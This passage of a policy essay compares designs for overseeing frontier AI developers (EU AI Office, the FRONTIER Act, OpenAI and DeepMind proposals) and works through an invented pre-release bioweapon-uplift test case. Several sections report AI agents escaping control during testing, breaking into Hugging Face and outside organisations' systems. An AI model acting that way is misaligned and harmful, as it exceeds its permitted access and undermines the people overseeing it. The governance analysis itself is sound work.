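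### Do several regulators catch more than one?

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in 1969 with an idea from engineering. A machine with a backup part fails only if both the original part and the backup fail. If *n* regulators independently examine the same hazard, and each catches it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If three hypothetical regulators each independently catch a hazard with probability 0.6, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. But officials who know that two other agencies are checking may check less carefully. If each regulator's probability falls to 0.4, the combined probability is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. That is still better than one diligent regulator at 0.6, and the three would do worse only if each one's probability fell below about 0.26.

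Michael Ting, another political scientist, studied this free riding in a formal model in 2003. He found that extra agencies help most when the politicians in charge and the agencies want different things, because one agency may do what another won't. They help less when at least one agency already shares the politicians' goals, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. On Ting's reasoning, a government that trusts its AI testers has less to gain from a second team than one that suspects them of serving the industry.

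Shared blind spots do similar damage even if every regulator works hard. Suppose three regulators all miss a fifth of hazards because they rely on the same information from the developer, and each catches 75% of the rest. Each regulator still catches 60% of all hazards, but together they catch only 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 79%. Adding more regulators with the same blind spot could not raise the figure above 80%. For frontier AI this is probably the larger problem, since regulators without their own testers would all rely on the same safety report.

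More checks also block more safe products. If any of three regulators can block a product, and each independently blocks 10% of safe ones, a safe product has a 27% chance of being blocked. Something like this happened to engineered animals and insects, although regulators usually delayed them rather than refusing them outright.

Landau's arithmetic is a poor argument for sectoral regulation because it requires several regulators to look at the same hazard, whereas dividing AI by field of use normally gives each hazard to one regulator. The medicines regulator would have a 0.6 chance of catching a faulty medical chatbot, and the aviation authority would not increase that chance. If a fifth of hazards belonged to no field, the system would catch 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of all hazards.

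### Risks without a sector

Existing regulators cover most harms from using AI. In the United States, the FDA can act on a diagnostic tool, the road safety agency on a self-driving car, bank regulators on a biased lending system and the Federal Trade Commission on fraud. Countries with no frontier developer have a further reason to focus on use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports an argument that they can make the most progress by governing how people deploy models built elsewhere.

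The dangers that set frontier models apart, such as help with weapons and agents that escape control, don't belong to any one sector. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the White House approach leaves no regulator with the power to set binding limits on them. The Center accepts that existing agencies may oversee familiar applications reasonably well. But under the March recommendations, states could not regulate model development, and no federal body would do so in their place.

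When the Center published this in March, it called these risks hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. No hospital, bank or airline had deployed the models, so no sectoral regulator had a reason to be watching. Sectoral regulators also get involved late when a new model can help design a pathogen, because the model has that ability before it has any customers.

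Oversight at the developer also has limits. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that developers know most about testing and early signs of catastrophe, and that acting at the developer can come before a dangerous ability spreads. But it warns of "authority without consequence", because a developer can control what a model may do without bearing the results where people use it. That is a good reason to keep a regulator at the point of use, but doing so does not provide a regulator for the training stage.

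### Can existing powers stretch?

Defenders of the sectoral approach reply that general laws already cover much of this gap. Several of those laws have been tested in the past three years.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. This applied an old statute to models still in training. But the requirement rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The export controls of June 2026 showed that another old law could be used to take a finished model off the market, although that law is much better suited to controlling sales abroad than to dealing with accidents inside a laboratory.

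Product safety law adapts less well to AI. The FDA's authority over a medical device depends on what the maker intends it to do, so a developer that sells a general assistant and disclaims medical use can stay largely outside it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was set up to regulate physical goods such as toys and heaters, and it mostly acts after they have gone on sale. Neither agency is equipped to assess a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Governments can reduce that danger by regulating the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. This is a strong use of sectoral regulation because it works whichever model gave the advice. However, it doesn't reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking, because hackers don't need laboratory supplies.

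Liability is the most flexible of the existing tools. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her teenage son's suicide. Courts could also make a developer pay for damage done by an AI agent that escaped during training. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful even if no regulator understands how their models work.

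However, a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, victims can recover at most 5% of their losses, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to worry about the other 95%. The White House's March recommendations would also limit this tool by stopping states from penalising developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models.

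Courts may also limit how far agencies can extend existing laws to new technology. The FDA reversed itself and claimed power over tobacco in 1996, the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the power in 2009. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. NSCEB expects this to make it harder for agencies to apply old laws to new biotechnology products, and an AI developer could use the same ruling to challenge regulators that apply old laws to AI.

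Existing law can therefore punish a good deal of harm and sometimes halt a release, but it gives the government little control over training, and that control depends on who is president. Congress could close that gap and still regulate by sector. A sector is a field of activity with its own firms and hazards, and building frontier models has become one, with five or six large American companies. Those companies could have their own regulator, as nuclear plants do, while hospitals and banks stay with the officials who already know them.

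## Designs that split the functions, tested on one case

A regulator for frontier developers would not have to do all four jobs of oversight itself. American aviation has divided them for half a century. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and can ground the aircraft. In 1975 Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA, so that the board could criticise the department freely.

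Companies and legislators have proposed several ways to divide the work of overseeing frontier AI, and the European Union already operates one. The designs differ in who tests the models, who writes the rules, who can stop a release, who hears appeals and who pays.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the EU budget pays for it. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, normally has to test it for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The developer does most of the testing, and the Office checks its documents. If the documents don't settle a question, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

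If a company builds a recruitment tool on one of these models and the tool discriminates against women, the national authority can act against the tool, but only the Commission can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the underlying model. The developer can challenge such an order in the EU's courts, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

No single head of government can direct the Office. A French president who wanted lenient treatment for Mistral would have to win over the Commission, which also has to deal with 26 other governments. But the Office has a double mandate, since some of its units promote European AI.

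The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and its first cases concern that summer's escapes, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and, during testing, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

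Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. So almost five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, no formal case had begun. Part of the delay came from the date the Office's powers started, and a fine does not need to be quick.

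The doubt about the Office's scope matters more, because the Act exempts research and both escapes began during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If the experts are right, the Office can regulate a model once it is on the market but not the training and testing that come before.

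### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American attempt to separate testing from stopping. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July as the successor to their Great American AI Act draft.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these companies must hire a private verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. If the verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths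 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

The Secretary, and not the Under Secretary, can then suspend the model's training, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer first if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and carries the burden of proof, but can also choose the hearing officer.
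3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the appeals court.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The bill limits this abuse by barring a second provisional order on the same facts, and Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. But the Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders.

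The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent a repeat of the June export controls, because Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could give the same reason.

The weakest part of the bill is the office that would run the system. One sentence in the definitions creates the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. Within 180 days, this official would have to open a channel for incident reports and write rules for company safety plans, for verifiers, and for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. The bill authorises no money or special hiring powers, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence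 Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had a section on the existing testing centre, but the July bill leaves the centre out. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, although better training methods may make smaller models dangerous.

Congress funds most agencies through separate spending bills, and a committee could still add the missing powers. But the office may be small partly by design. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rule-making authority as "narrow".

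### Where Congress stands

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In June, the House science committee had approved a narrower bill to put the testing centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer publicly urged House leaders to act at once, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

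On 19 November Beyer, his fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with a revised FRONTIER Act and with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None overrides stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on several frontier risks. The MONITOR Act is the strictest about releases, requiring developers to get approval before each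 one.

None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration is thus introducing one part of the FRONTIER Act's design without a statute.

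The choice of the Commerce Department goes back to a Senate debate in 2024. That April, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal licensing of the most powerful models and listed four options for who should run it: a committee of existing departments, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. Commerce had the standards institute and the export control officials, and Energy had laboratories that already handle nuclear secrets. A committee could draw on each department's experts, but, like the biotechnology committee, it might be unable to settle disagreements between its members.

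By December 2024 the senators had chosen Commerce. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, led by its own Under Secretary. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. All three current bills would also put the regulator in Commerce rather than the White House.

### A compulsory test with no veto

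OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Order 14409. The plan would make the testing centre permanent, give it access to classified computers and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

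The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Companies above a certain level would also need regular assessments by outside firms that the centre had certified. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers that wanted government customers another reason to cooperate.

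This would fix a serious fault in the current system, because companies could no longer choose whether to be tested. It would also give lobbyists less to fight over, since the centre would not issue permits. But OpenAI is one of the companies the centre would test, and one clause would help developers a great deal by letting them release a model without penalty if the centre missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware. If five companies each submitted one model a month and the centre could test only two, the other three would legally go out untested. A government that wanted testing to fail would only have to keep the centre's budget at its present size.

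### The industry-funded watchdog

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a rival plan on 14 July. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI version would have a board of independent technical experts and would test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers could choose whether to take part at first, but would later have to do so to release a frontier model in the United States.

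Within days, news reports described a similar plan inside the administration. According to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. The lack of a defined role for the SEC is odd because it mainly oversees securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private companies. Since then, the administration has acted publicly through the Super Intelligence Force instead.

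Industry money would solve the pay problem by letting the body offer engineers salaries closer to those at companies, but it would also make the body depend on the companies it tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Nguyen has worked on the government side of this problem at the NSA, and Tabassi at the standards institute.

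FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending almost any one of them. But an oversight body funded equally by five AI developers would lose a fifth of its budget if one withdrew. To keep companies from withdrawing quietly, Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally. They would also split the work three ways. Neutral funding would pay for deciding what "safe" means, the companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as the research group RAND would run the evaluations.

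A private body may also lack the power to act alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that blocked a release on its own authority could face the same objection.

| | EU AI Office | FRONTIER Act, July version | OpenAI's blueprint | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Developers, with checks by the Office | Developers and private verifiers | The government's testing centre, plus certified firms | The body's own experts, with national laboratories |
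| Writes the rules | EU legislators and the Commission | The Under Secretary | Congress, with standards from the centre | The body, under federal supervision |
| Can stop a release | The Commission | The Commerce Secretary | Only the developer | The body, once taking part is compulsory |
| Hears appeals | EU courts | The Secretary, then federal courts | Nobody, as there is no order to appeal | The supervising agency and courts, if it follows FINRA |
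| Pays | The EU budget | Taxpayers for the office, developers for verifiers | Taxpayers for the centre, developers for outside firms | Developers |

### Ten days before release

An invented case shows how much these choices matter. A developer plans to release a model in ten days. Testers gave 40 volunteers with no laboratory training a harmless exercise that resembles one difficult stage of making a biological weapon. Nine of the 20 who used the model succeeded, compared with three of the 20 who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour in about one in 24 such trials.

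The developer disputes the result, saying the groups were too small and the testers used a version without the final safeguards. A larger trial of the finished version would take three weeks, so somebody has to decide whether to delay the release by 11 days to run it.

| Design | Who in government knows | Who decides | Time to a hold | Who hears the developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agency under the head of government | The agency and the leader's office | The agency's head or the leader | Hours | Courts, and informally the leader |
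| Independent specialised regulator | Its commissioners and staff | The chair for a few days, then a vote | About a day | Courts |
| Sectoral regulators alone | Possibly nobody | The developer | No hold, unless officials stretch another law | No decision to appeal |
| Industry-funded body | The supervising agency, if the body tells it | The body's board, perhaps with the agency's approval | Days to weeks | The agency, then courts |
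| Testing institute, with the stop power elsewhere | The institute and a named official | The official | One to three days | A hearing, then courts |

The agency under the head of government can act the same afternoon and bring in the health and defence ministries. The developer's chief executive may also reach the leader that afternoon, and the leader does not have to wait for the larger trial. The June export controls worked much like this, although no such agency exists.

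In an independent regulator, the chair could order a short hold, as the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can at a nuclear plant. The commissioners would then vote on whether to extend it and publish their reasons. The process would be slower and more predictable, though in the United States the president could now dismiss a commissioner over a vote.

Under sectoral regulation alone, the result would come from the company's own testers, and no medicines regulator would have the right to see it or the power to act on it. The company might delay the release out of caution, as several developers did when they added safeguards in 2025. If it did not, protection would depend on safeguards at later steps towards a weapon, such as screening by firms that make DNA to order.

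An industry-funded body would probably have learned of the problem more than ten days before release, because it would have had the model for up to 30 days. It could also afford to start the larger trial immediately. But if the case arose while participation was still voluntary, the developer could release the model anyway and accept the bad publicity.

If an official outside the institute held the power to order a hold, the institute would send that official a written finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could use up to 72 of the 240 hours left before the Commerce Secretary heard anything. In Britain, AISI produces findings, but no minister has a specific legal power to act on them.

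All five designs also need a rule for what happens if nobody has decided by the tenth day. The developer could then release the model under OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, but not under the MONITOR Act. An official who fears blame for any decision can make none, so the default would settle many close cases.

### Three ways to spoil it

A captured official wants the release to go ahead. In the agency under the leader, one such person at the top can overrule the testers and rewrite their report, because the testers work for the agency. In a commission, the companies would need to capture a majority of its members, and the votes would be public. An industry-funded body might approve the release without any interference, because its founders could have set a lenient threshold years before. If the testing institute is separate, the official can ignore its finding but can't change it,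 and a later inquiry could read it.

Some designs could help an official hide how the decision was made. An office beside the president can shield its advice from information requests for years, and those requests don't cover a private body. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt the verifiers' reports, but it would require the company to publish a redacted version within 30 days. If the finding in this case came in a regular report, the public might read it 20 days after the release. That is late when the risk involves a pathogen, though still early compared with the Atomic Energy Commission's disclosures.

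A hostile official who wants to hurt this company would have the fewest means of doing so under sectoral regulation, which is the best argument for that design in this case. In the agency under the leader, the official could use a weak result like nine against three to justify a hold of months. On the board of an industry-funded body, the hostile party may be a competitor that wants to release first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary would have 45 days before any judge could look at the evidence. The official could do much less damage if the law let a hold continue only with the written support of a separate testing institute.

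That protection fails if one person controls both functions. The FRONTIER Act formally separates them, but the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who licenses the verifiers and can revoke their licences. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss nearly anyone in such a chain, whatever their department. Splitting the functions therefore protects a company or the public less in the United States than in a country where a statute can still give the head of the testing institute a secure term.

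None of the designs lets an outsider appeal a decision to allow the release. The developer can go to court over 11 days of lost sales, but someone who fears a pandemic usually can't. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Officials who expect a lawsuit from only one side have a reason to lean towards that side. Giving a testing institute the right to send its finding to the legislature would partly correct this, because somebody with standing and knowledge could then object.

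### Objections to splitting

The most common objection is that when responsibility is divided, nobody can be held accountable. If the model in this case later helped someone release a pathogen, the official would say the finding was unclear and the testers would say he ignored it. But the same confusion can arise inside one agency, where there is less of a record. Requiring the testers to sign a finding that states how confident they are, and the official to sign a reply, would let anyone see afterwards whose judgement failed.

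Signatures do not help an official who can't interpret "about once in 24 trials", so testers and officials would have to agree in advance which results trigger a hold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a version of this. The standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level, as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Rules like these would make much of the dispute a question of measurement, although borderline cases would remain.

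Splitting the functions adds hours or days for handovers between bodies, which a single agency would not need. Letting the testers order a short stop themselves, as a mine inspector can, would save most of that time, but that power would also create some reason to lobby the institute. Much of the time pressure comes from testing finished models just before release. The hazard-level proposal would put independent examiners inside the companies, like the officials who work inside large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner there could have seen the biology result weeks before anyone set a release date.

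A tester without power may also find its advice ignored, as the American testing centre did in June and the NTSB has for decades. The law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of them. But after a rail collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems to stop trains before they crash, which was sound advice but expensive to follow. Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

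The board's lack of power is also an advantage. It can be blunt because it doesn't have to weigh the downsides of its advice or defend its own earlier decisions. A tester that could also license models would have approved last year's model, which would give it a reason to doubt an alarming result this year.

The aviation rule needs changing for AI, because 90 days is too long to wait for an answer when the release is ten days away. The official would have to reply before the release date, and the developer could not release the model until the reply arrived. In the invented case, an official who thought the first trial too weak could still allow the release on the tenth day, but only by signing a document that said so.
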